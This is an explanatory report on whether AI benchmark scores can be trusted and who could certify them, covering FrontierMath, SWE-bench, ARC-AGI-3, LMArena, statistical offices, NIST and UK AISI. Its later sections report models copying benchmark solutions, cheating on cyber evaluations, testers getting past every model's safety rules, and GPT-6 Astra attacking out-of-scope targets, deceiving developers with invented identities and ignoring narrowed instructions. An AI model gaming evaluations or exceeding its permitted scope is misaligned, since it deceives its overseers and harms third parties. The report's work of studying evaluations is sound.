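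Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the ranking of models stayed similar after the corrections, while scores rose for all of them. The errors therefore did not badly mislead people who had used FrontierMath to compare models, but they did mislead people who had used it to judge how good the models were at mathematics. If each of the 147 errors had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 percent on the old version, not far above GPT-5.4 Pro's 50 percent on Tiers 1 to 3. On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on those tiers.

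The distinction matters for certification because a safety rule usually depends on an absolute score. If a fifth of the answer keys for Northfield's hacking tasks were wrong and N4 really solved 24 percent, it would score about 19 percent, just under the threshold, and go on general release. Its competitors would all lose points in the same way, so the ranking would not reveal the problem.

FrontierMath's harness is better documented. Epoch AI publishes the prompt, the code and the limits. A model may run Python, must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and is cut off at 1,000,000. Outsiders can read full records of runs on the twelve public problems. Epoch AI has not always used this setup. It ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because the usual setup kept timing out, and the model scored 31 percent, beating the previous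 record of 19 percent. Epoch AI disclosed the change, but it could account for some of the jump.

In Epoch AI's favor, it found the errors itself, published how many there were and kept the old version available. It is also much more open about its funding than it was in 2024. But OpenAI's ownership of the problems still limits outside checks. Under the terms Epoch AI described, it may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it may not show the questions and answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. An independent certifier would need that permission to see them, even though OpenAI's own models are scored on the benchmark.

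### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

For SWE-bench, a developer has acted as the certifier. The benchmark, released in 2023, consists of real bugs that users reported in open-source software. A model gets the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must fix the bug. It passes if its code passes hidden tests taken from the human programmers' own fix.

The original SWE-bench tasks had many flaws, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The whole industry used it. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped supporting the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in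 59.4 percent of them.

Most of the flaws concerned scoring. In one task, the original repair added a function called "get_annotation". The task description does not mention that name, but the hidden tests require it, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another, the original repair fixed three separate faults, but the description given to the model covers only one, so a model can fix that fault properly and still fail.

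The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, which is probably where most of the unfair tasks are. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because nobody reaudited the other 362. Some of those could have tests so lax that incorrect fixes pass, and an audit that starts from failures will miss most of these tasks.

OpenAI also found contamination. Its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one, the model mentioned a detail that the hidden tests required but the task description did not clearly ask for, and it correctly named the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task to try to get them to recite the solution. All three could reproduce parts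 of some solutions or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID number. GPT-5 had seen the solutions and might have given hints, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for them.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had built to be harder and more realistic. OpenAI retracted the recommendation less than five months later. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 percent of the whole set. Human engineers, five to a task, also reviewed them and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent of the whole set. OpenAI estimated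 that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken.

OpenAI had a clear interest in the result when it audited SWE-bench Pro, a test on which its own models are scored. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. When Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, replaced SWE-bench Pro with another benchmark in its coding index, the same system rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The timing was also convenient for OpenAI. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the audit appeared on July 8, 2026, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

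There are still good reasons to believe the findings. The tasks are public, so any competent programmer can check whether a test requires something the description left out. The first audit also exposed contamination in OpenAI's own models. Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June, before OpenAI's audit, because some models were copying the solution from the project's version history. OpenAI did not list that fault, but it is another reason not to rely on the scores.

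I would worry more about the choice of what to audit than about any individual finding.

OpenAI decides which benchmarks to examine and when, and a developer has little reason to scrutinize a test on which its models do well. OpenAI's two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and so let incomplete repairs pass. The human engineers gave this as the most common problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1 percent. Such tests raise scores, so a developer gains if an audit misses them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI missed them on purpose, and it published the discrepancy itself.

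Developers have the money, run records and motive to find benchmark tasks that are unfair to their models, so it would be wasteful to ignore their audits. But a sensible rule would treat each audit as a complaint and have a panel with no stake in the scores rule on every flagged task. The panel should also examine a random sample of the unflagged tasks.

### How much 219 broken tasks matter

Thirty percent of the 731 tasks is 219, which leaves 512 sound ones. A score of 80.3 percent means 587 passes, so at least 75 of them must have come from broken tasks.

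The calculation assumes that OpenAI's estimate of 30 percent is right, that the score covers all 731 tasks, and that each task counts equally. Seventy-five is the minimum however good the model is, and the real number is probably higher. If the model passed 90 percent of the sound tasks, for example, 126 of its passes would be on broken ones.

A model can pass a broken task in several ways. The tests may check too little, so an incomplete repair passes. The model may have seen the original repair in training and learned which function name the tests require. It may also have guessed what the programmers had in mind, which takes some skill. A pass on a broken task is therefore poor evidence that the model can do the work described, though it doesn't prove cheating.

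The same numbers limit what the score can say about the sound tasks. At worst, the model passed all 219 broken tasks and only 368 of the 512 sound ones, or 71.9 percent. At best, it passed every sound task. The result depends somewhat on whose count of broken tasks one uses:

| Count of broken tasks | Sound tasks | Fewest passes on broken tasks | Possible score on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (agents with a researcher) | 531 | 56 | 72.9 to 100 percent |
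| 219 (30 percent estimate) | 512 | 75 | 71.9 to 100 percent |
| 249 (human engineers) | 482 | 105 | 70.1 to 100 percent |

These ranges are wide enough to change a ranking. Under the 30 percent estimate, a second model with 512 passes, or 70 percent, might have passed every sound task and no broken one. It would then be better at programming despite scoring ten points lower. That is an extreme case, and FrontierMath's rankings changed fairly little after its corrections. But a benchmark with this many broken tasks can't support the leads of two or three points that companies advertise.

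If the certifier publishes a list of the broken tasks an audit finds, anyone with the old run records can drop those tasks and recalculate the score without running the model again. This is a good reason to require developers to keep the result for every task, not just the total.

### ARC-AGI-3 and LMArena

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of small game-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, builds the environments and runs the official tests. On September 3, 2026, it reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that let it use OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in context during a long task.

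Both scores are correct, but they have different uses. Someone comparing Astra with a rival's model should use 62.7 percent, since both models would have worked under the same conditions. The 99.9 percent score shows what Astra can do with good software around it, which is more relevant when the ability being tested is dangerous. A certificate that gave only "GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" and a number would be useless for either purpose.

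Of the four cases, the foundation's "verified" label is the closest to a certificate. It means the foundation ran the model itself, under its own testing rules, on tasks it does not publish. The label therefore gives much better assurance about custody, scoring and test conditions than a developer's own report does. It cannot establish what is in the developer's training data. The foundation calls the hidden tasks "semi-private" because testing a company's model means sending the tasks to that company's servers. The label also does not provide an outside opinion on the tasks, since the foundation designed the benchmark.

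LMArena has no answer keys. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and LMArena ranks the models by these votes. The ranking is fair only if all developers compete under the same conditions, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that they did not. It found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, and it counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. It also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. Companies can use this data to learn what voters like.

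LMArena replied that its policy on pre-release testing was public, that such testing helps developers find the version people prefer, and that the paper's simulations were flawed. The second point has some merit. If the 27 versions really differ in quality, choosing the best one improves the product, and the product deserves a higher rank.

Some of the difference will be luck. If all 27 versions were equally good and their errors independent, the luckiest would score about two standard errors above its true rating. New votes after the release would gradually correct this, provided the company released the version it had tested and LMArena did not let the early votes dominate. An outsider can't tell how much of a rank is luck without knowing how many versions the company tried, so a certifier would publish the number of versions tried beside the rank, whether or not it allowed private testing.

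### Having outsiders run the tests

Developers still run most of the benchmarks in their launch announcements themselves, using different methods. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks, while OpenAI for a long time used a subset of 477. A model that passes 80 percent of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 76 to 81 percent on all 500. Anthropic averaged Claude Opus 4.6's results over 25 runs and those of later models over five, while Google used ten runs. Each of these choices is defensible, but the resulting scores often appear together in one chart.

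One proposal would take this work away from developers entirely. At least a week before release, a developer would give an outside body access to the finished model and name the benchmarks it wanted to report. The outside body would run them by a standard method and publish the results on launch day. If the developer believed its model needed special software, the outside body would run the benchmarks with and without it and report both results, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. Different organizations could specialize in programming, biology or cybersecurity. They could also run one company's private tests on its rivals' models without showing the rivals the tasks.

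Part of this proposal already exists. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, describes how it runs that benchmark on all models with a uniform setup. This removes differences in harness but doesn't fix the broken tasks, so CAIS could run every model perfectly and still publish scores that contain dozens of doubtful passes. The proposal would therefore work only alongside some check on the benchmarks themselves.

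Expert review of a benchmark's tasks would probably cost more than running models on them. Under FrontierMath's limits, one run through all 338 problems uses at most about 338 million tokens. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, five runs would cost under $34,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer, although long programming tasks can cost more. OpenAI's original review for SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 individual expert judgments. A later audit of 138 of its tasks took at least 828 more, and an audit of SWE-bench Pro took 1,430. Assuming an hour per judgment, that is nearly four years of full-time work for one person, and both benchmarks were still discredited.

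AI tools are making it easier to check benchmark data for errors. OpenAI observes that models can now inspect tasks, tests and run records much more thoroughly than before, and Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath also began with AI assistance. A certifier that used one company's model to look for errors might favor that company. Using models from several companies, with people making the final decision, should reduce that risk.

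The proposal would also add a week to developers' work before launch, which is a long time when they are competing to release. Even so, the evaluator would have little time to start again if it found a fault in the setup on the sixth day. The outside body might also test a version that customers never get. Rerunning a random sample of the tasks on the public product after launch would take little work and would catch large differences between the two versions.

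Security would also suffer, because more people would have access to unreleased models and the test tasks would pass through the servers of every company tested. A written promise not to store the tasks would help, as would cryptographic custody, but a benchmark that many companies have run will not stay secret forever. The outside body would have to keep replacing tasks, which would take more expert time.

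A developer that chooses its own benchmarks can easily make its model look better than it is. It could request ten and announce only the best three, or leave out those on which it expects to do badly. Publishing every requested result would address the first problem. The second requires a core list of benchmarks for every frontier model, chosen by someone other than the developers.

Developers have little reason to accept such a list voluntarily, since each can now pick the method and the comparison that suit it. Large customers could change this by refusing to buy models without outside scores. A government department that spends hundreds of millions on AI has good reason to ask for them and could do so without a new law. Until then, developers could at least agree on one method for each public benchmark, with the same tasks, number of runs and reasoning settings, and rerun their older models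 under it. Developers would still run the tests themselves, but their scores would be comparable, and outsiders could repeat the tests once the models were public.

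## Could statistical agencies certify AI evaluation data?

Most people and organizations that vouch for benchmark data today built the benchmark, paid for it or have models scored on it. National statistical offices have none of these ties. Governments, unions and investors rely on figures from offices such as Statistics Canada and the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), even when they dislike the numbers. Such an office might also be able to vouch for the tasks and answer keys behind AI scores.

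### What protects official statistics

Statistical offices work for governments that would often prefer more favorable numbers. Kroese (2025), who heads the International Monetary Fund's statistics department, argues in *Instilling Trust through Statistics* that the law therefore has to protect these offices from outside interference, so that statisticians choose the methods and publish the findings on professional grounds.

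Working rules support the legal protection. Offices announce release dates well in advance, so a minister can't hold back a bad unemployment figure until after an election. They publish their methods, so outsiders can see whether a change in a figure came from the economy or from a new method. They also keep each person's and company's answers confidential and use them only for statistics. A company can then report its wage bill honestly without worrying that the tax authority will see it.

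The United Nations set out these norms in its Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which its Statistical Commission adopted in 1994 and the General Assembly endorsed in 2014. The ten principles call for impartial statistics available to everyone on equal terms, methods chosen on professional grounds, open information about sources, and strict confidentiality. They also entitle a statistical agency to comment on misuse of its figures. No court enforces the principles, so their force in any country depends on that country's laws and habits.

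Some of these rules would help with AI test data. OpenAI published its criticism of SWE-bench Pro the day before it released a new model. A statistical office would have announced the date of such an audit in advance, so the timing would have raised fewer questions. Published methods seem harder to combine with secret test tasks, but price statisticians do something similar when they explain how they choose shops and products for the inflation index without naming the shops.

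### Accrediting other people's numbers

In the UK, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) assesses other bodies' statistics against a code of practice, and those that comply may carry the label "accredited official statistics". The OSR is separate from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), although both belong to the UK Statistics Authority.

The Department for Transport publishes road death totals based on police records. Its *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, provisional estimates* (2026) carries the label and estimates 1,556 deaths in 2025, a figure that will change once the department has finished checking the year's data. Accreditation therefore covers how the department produces the figures, and does not guarantee that 1,556 is right. A certificate for evaluation data could work the same way. It would state that the owner writes, checks, stores and corrects the tasks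 properly, and it would stay valid when the owner replaced leaked tasks.

The same release also shows a weakness, because the independent review it cites took place in July 2009. A review that old may be acceptable for road deaths, which people count in much the same way every year, but AI evaluations can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, for example, lasted less than five months.

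An accreditor also has to be willing to withdraw the label. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew it from police-recorded crime in England and Wales, amid evidence that forces were failing to record crimes. Like AI developers, the forces produced the numbers used to judge them. Later that year the police inspectorate examined the forces' records and estimated that about 19 percent of reported crimes had not been recorded. The Authority could withdraw the label because of doubts about how the data were produced, but inspectors needed access to police files to measure the problem.

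According to the OSR's *Public confidence and use of statistics*, the code also requires producers to publish a strategy for involving the public, including people who may never use the statistics. If the same rule applied to AI test data, job applicants could have a say in whether anyone tests how N4 screens applications.

### What the proposals ask for

The argument for involving statistical offices draws on several proposals that stop short of making them certifiers.

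The OECD's *National statistical offices as emerging trusted intermediaries in data governance* (2025) examines 16 offices and finds that many now help public bodies, researchers and sometimes private companies share data with each other. These offices run secure research environments, in which approved researchers can analyze confidential data under the office's control. The same arrangement would suit secret test tasks, since a model could be tested inside the environment without sending the tasks to the developer's servers. However, the office would need a great deal of hardware to run a frontier model, and the developer would have to trust the office with the weights. The OECD also stresses that offices need more money for their expanding roles.

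*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments measure AI as continuously as they measure inflation. Officials would set the objectives and keep the core data, while universities and companies would do some of the work under contract. One model for this monitoring was a 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement institute, which tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found that their accuracy differed between demographic groups.

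Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access to company information, so governments would test only what an ordinary customer can get. Clark worked at Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in that limit. Under it, a government could not search training data for test tasks or examine a model before release, though officials could still check answer keys. They also predicted that without public measurement, private companies would fund schemes that served their own commercial interests. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, which fits that prediction at least in part.

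The Royal Statistical Society, the UK's professional body for statisticians, wants statistical expertise inside regulators, but none of the three 2026 documents described here asks for a statistical agency to certify anything. In March, the Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) recommended a common framework under which regulators would require measures of uncertainty, results for subgroups and tests of robustness. In July, *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) asked for statistical units within regulators or a pool of experts that several regulators share. It also asked for powers to make companies generate evidence about high-risk systems, since companies often have little incentive to look for harm. The Society's August letter to the Minister for AI, *AI policy and the role of statistics in evaluation and regulation* (2026), repeated the requests for expertise and powers.

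The Society's members would fill many of the jobs it recommends, so it isn't a neutral party. Its July case studies also come from healthcare, education and finance, where a regulator can watch a system in use. But testers need to know whether N4 can break into a power company's network before anyone uses it that way. The Society's general point still applies to frontier tests, because developers publish single scores without any measure of uncertainty.

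Statisticians inside the offices have gone slightly further. In *The Future of National Statistical Organisations*, Rahman (2025) and staff from 12 organizations think statistical offices are well placed to assess the quality of machine-learning models and should ensure that statistics produced by others follow the official principles. That is close to certification, but they mean models used to produce statistics.

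Turbes (2024), in *Setting the Standard*, suggests the simpler use of checking AI systems' accuracy against official statistics. A statistical office could write questions about its own published figures, since it is already the authority on the answers. This would address a current worry in the OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026), which warns that chatbots can drop a reference period or a note about revisions when they repeat official figures. Writing these questions would be a good first project, although it would teach the office little about judging hacking tasks.

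### NIST's statistical guidance

National measurement institutes are more involved in AI testing than statistical offices are. NIST, for example, houses CAISI, and in February 2026 it published guidance on analyzing benchmark results, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026).

The guidance distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of those questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

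NIST also recommends a type of statistical model that estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest version, if p is the chance of a correct answer,

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

A system with ability 2 then has an 88 percent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50 percent chance at difficulty 2 and a 12 percent chance at difficulty 4. NIST fitted models of this type to the results of 22 AI systems on three benchmarks. The estimates were often more precise than those from current methods, but the models require extra assumptions. The models can also help identify faulty questions. If strong systems keep failing a question that weaker ones get right, someone should check the answer key.

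The method also separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. This matters for dangerous abilities because an attacker can try many times. Suppose N4 solves 14 percent of Northfield's hacking tasks on the first attempt. If it always solves the same 28 tasks and no others, ten attempts at each task will still give 14 percent. If it has a 14 percent chance on every task, ten independent attempts at each will solve about 78 percent of them. N4 would be much more dangerous in the second case.

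In July NIST went further and began holding test data itself. NIST (2026) describes its AI Technology Evaluation program as a neutral third party that tests volunteered models on unpublished data. Outside organizations supply the data and tasks, and NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The program started with three tests (on quantum dots, genomics data and video events) and results from one model. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks.

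NIST's AITE is probably the closest thing to a public custodian of AI test data, but it is not a certification scheme. The *AITE FAQ* states that NIST does not endorse products and that readers should not expect similar results on new tasks. NIST also lacks some of a statistical agency's protection, because the US rules on the independence of recognized statistical agencies do not cover it.

### What 42 out of 43 tells a reader

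Suppose N4 solves 42 of the 43 problems in a mathematics benchmark, or 97.7 percent. If those problems are a random sample of a much larger population of similar problems, what percentage of the whole population would N4 solve?

The usual formula for a 95 percent interval gives 93 to 102 percent, which is impossible. It works badly for small samples with scores near 0 or 100. Wilson's formula handles such cases better:

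(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 42/43, n = 43 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 88 to 99.6 percent. N4 might therefore fail anywhere from one in 250 to one in eight similar problems.

This interval, like the one for Northfield's hacking tasks, accounts for chance in which problems the benchmark contains, but not for a wrong answer key, contamination or a poor harness. If N4 answered each problem once, the interval also accounts for chance in how N4 answered. It assumes the problems were sampled at random, which is doubtful because benchmark writers usually pick problems that they find interesting or that current models fail. If several problems depend on the same trick, the 43 problems also contain less information than 43 independent ones.

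The interval is needed when somebody uses the score to say how good N4 is at mathematics, but not to certify only that N4 solved 42 of the 43 problems.

If a rival model solves 38 of the 43, N4 leads by more than nine percentage points. That lead could be luck, even if N4 solved everything the rival did and four more problems. If the models were equally good, each problem that only one of them solved would be a coin toss, and the chance that all four went to the same model would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5 percent. N4 would have to be ahead by six such problems for the chance to fall below 5 percent.

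The problem grows with the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear to differ at the 5 percent level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes ways to analyze all the models together and reports that doing so can change which ranking claims readers should believe. It also reports that its first attempt at one of these methods went wrong, which is a good reason to have specialists do this work. A statistical office could choose the method and decide how large a lead counts as meaningful before any model took the test.

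### Expertise, speed and powers

As far as public documents show, no national statistical office certifies AI evaluation data. The UK's government statisticians set up a steering group on AI at the start of 2026, but the Government Analysis Function's *Supporting the adoption of AI in government statistics* lists objectives only for their own use of AI.

One reason is lack of expertise. The OSR's *Innovation and regulatory evolution* finds that official statisticians still use AI mainly for research, testing and administrative support. They have little experience of trying to make a model misbehave, or of models that may act differently when tested, so for now they aren't qualified to judge whether N4 is safe. Checking a set of tasks is closer to their usual work, because they can draw the sample and hire mathematicians or security experts to examine it. FrontierMath had errors in 42 percent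 of its problems, so a random sample of ten would have had a better than 99 percent chance of including a faulty one. Reviewers would still have had to recognize the error, which the original reviewers often failed to do.

Statistical offices are also short of money and staff. Kroese reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' budget has fallen 22 percent since 2010, after inflation. In the UK, the response rate to the main employment survey fell below 15 percent in 2023, and the ONS temporarily suspended the estimates based on it. Offices with these problems should not take on AI tests without new funding.

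The slowness of statistical agencies is a smaller problem than it seems. Rahman and his coauthors concede that official figures often lag behind events, and an office that needed months could not certify a score before a model's release. But a set of tasks can stay in use across many releases, so the office could certify it once and recheck a random sample every few months. Statisticians also have long experience of replacing items in a series while keeping it comparable over time. When a product disappears from the shops, they replace it in the price index and link the two. A benchmark's custodian could replace leaked tasks in a similar way, by running several models on both the old and new sets during an overlap. Offices can also work quickly when they have to. The ONS and its partners set up a national survey of COVID-19 infections in April 2020 and published the first estimates in May.

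The lack of powers over developers is harder to solve. Many statistical offices can legally require companies to answer surveys, so Parliament or Congress could in principle let them demand training data and run records. But companies answer on the understanding that the office will use the information only for statistics and will not reveal any one company's answers. A certificate for N4's score is a public judgment on one company. If an office found the 200 hacking tasks in Northfield's training data, confidentiality would stop it from naming Northfield or telling a regulator. Publishing totals would not help much, because with so few frontier developers, readers could often guess who was responsible.

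Changing the law to allow such disclosures could do the office more harm than good, since companies might become less candid in the surveys on which economic statistics depend. This is a strong reason for statistical offices not to certify scores or audit findings. Certifying tasks and answer keys avoids the conflict because the certificate contains no information about a developer. The powers that the Royal Statistical Society wants would go to regulators, which already make decisions about named companies.

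### Political pressure

On August 1, 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hours earlier, the bureau had published weak job figures and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump claimed, without evidence, that the numbers were rigged. McEntarfer had a four-year term, but the law allows a president to end it early.

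The bureau's figures seem to have stayed reliable. Its next monthly report, under an acting commissioner, showed only 22,000 new jobs and revised June's figure to a loss. Career staff were using published methods, which makes quiet manipulation difficult. But future commissioners know they could be fired over an unwelcome figure. An AI score could be just as unwelcome to a government that wants a domestic developer to beat foreign rivals, or that has already bought a model that is about to fail.

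The UK separates its statistics regulator from the bodies that produce statistics, which offers some protection, but its system is also under strain. The OSR's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) reports that the country had no National Statistician in post.

This protection failed in Argentina. Kroese recounts that official inflation figures there diverged from independent estimates in the mid-2000s, and that by 2007 private analysts put inflation at up to three times the official rate. The analysts could challenge the government because anyone can record shop prices, but outsiders could not check a secret set of test tasks in the same way. There is also no guarantee that AI testers will disclose their methods. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration withheld key documents about its voluntary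 testing framework, despite an agreement with the nonprofit that had sued for them. A statistical office that held secret tasks could give copies to offices in other countries, and could publish the tasks after retiring them so that outsiders could recheck the answer keys.

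## Should governments test and certify the models themselves?

A specialized government body, unlike a statistical office, could test frontier models and report its findings about a particular developer. The UK, the US and the EU each have a body that examines frontier models, though their powers differ greatly.

### How other industries divide the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes to see when governments audit companies themselves and when they leave it to private auditors. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical devices, radio devices, company accounts, securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defense contractors. The ninth is European and covers large online platforms.

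They rated each industry low, medium or high on seven factors. Some concern the industry, such as how well anyone understands the risks, how badly outsiders could be hurt and how few companies dominate the market. Others concern the audit, such as how much it costs to verify a claim and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies did more of the auditing in industries with high ratings. In nuclear cybersecurity, officials inspect the plants and judge the evidence themselves. Private parties do most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts, because there are too many for officials to check and the potential harm is smaller.

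The preprint of the same paper, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high). It also estimates how many auditing staff each public body has, and how many it would have if its industry were as large as American generative AI was in 2024 ($25 billion).

| Industry | Average rating | Public body's auditing staff | Staff scaled to a $25 billion industry |
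|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, from below power grids to above nuclear plants. That range is too wide to determine whether governments should treat AI like power grids or like nuclear plants. The answer depends on how much weight one gives to the worst scenarios, which were more speculative in 2024 than they are now.

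Stein and colleagues give those scenarios a lot of weight. They want a public body, or experts it appoints, to run tests that concern critical risks such as national security, require more access to the model than customers have, and involve sensitive information. A test of whether N4, with its safety filters off, can break into a power company would meet all three conditions. A mathematics benchmark meets none of them, so a private firm could run it under public oversight. Private auditors could also check whether Northfield's managers followed their own release policy, since auditors in other industries already have mature methods for this.

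Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU would need hundreds of staff, many of them technical specialists. The scaled figures are weak evidence for this, because the nuclear estimate extrapolates from 40 people and, as they concede, an industry's revenue is a poor guide to how many audits it needs. But a rough bottom-up count gives a similar answer. They assume that testing for a single threat can take up to a dozen auditors, so separate teams for four threats at five developers could come to 240 people, or fewer if the same team visited the developers in turn.

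The study's bigger limitation is that it describes who audits whom without measuring whether the audits work. Aviation has one of the highest ratings and a large public staff, yet the US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Stein and colleagues suggest that a government team testing AI might include senior representatives of the developer. The developer's staff could explain how the model works, but they should have no part in judging the results.

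The history of oversight in aviation, medical products and nuclear cybersecurity offers a better argument for public testing. Officials in these fields learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote more standardized guidelines, and over time let private auditors take on more of the work. Frontier AI has few settled methods to hand over, so a government that never tests models would have trouble telling good private auditors from bad ones.

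### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements for access before release. These agreements give it much more access than customers get. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute can switch off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, which lets it measure what a model could do for an attacker who got around them.

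In the summer of 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the US with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports the claim and his warning that binding rules could follow if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. By September that access was in doubt. Politico, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

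On October 12 Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome." That reliance is a serious problem for a would-be certifier, which has to recheck models after certifying them and can't promise to do so if a foreign government can interrupt its access.

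The UK AI Security Institute publishes a lot for a body that depends on voluntary access, including results for individual models, free testing software, studies of its own methods and a regular Frontier AI Trends Report. One of the studies, published in July 2026, found cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations, so the dispute over N4's 16 stolen flags would be routine. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from DSIT, the government department responsible for the institute, says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours. The testers could still get past the protections of every system they tried.

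None of this is certification. UK AISI reports what a model did under stated conditions without passing or failing it, and DSIT says the trends report is not meant to make policy recommendations. This fits the institute's earlier view that the science was too immature for evaluations to certify a system as safe.

A public tester can report detailed results without giving a verdict, as UK AISI did for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag exercises like Northfield's. Mythos Preview solved the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025, 73 percent of the time. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in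 three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

With three successes in ten attempts, Wilson's formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 11 to 60 percent for the success rate, so the result shows that Mythos Preview could complete the attack but gives only a rough idea of how often. UK AISI also pointed out that the network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once the model had access to them, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

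Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, of an attack on industrial equipment. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version completed all of the institute's simulations. A certificate based on the April failure would have been out of date by May.

### GPT-6 Astra and an unwelcome result

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release, with the cyber filters off, to see whether it would attack targets outside the scope of a security exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others use, in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers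 and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It still completed some attacks after the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

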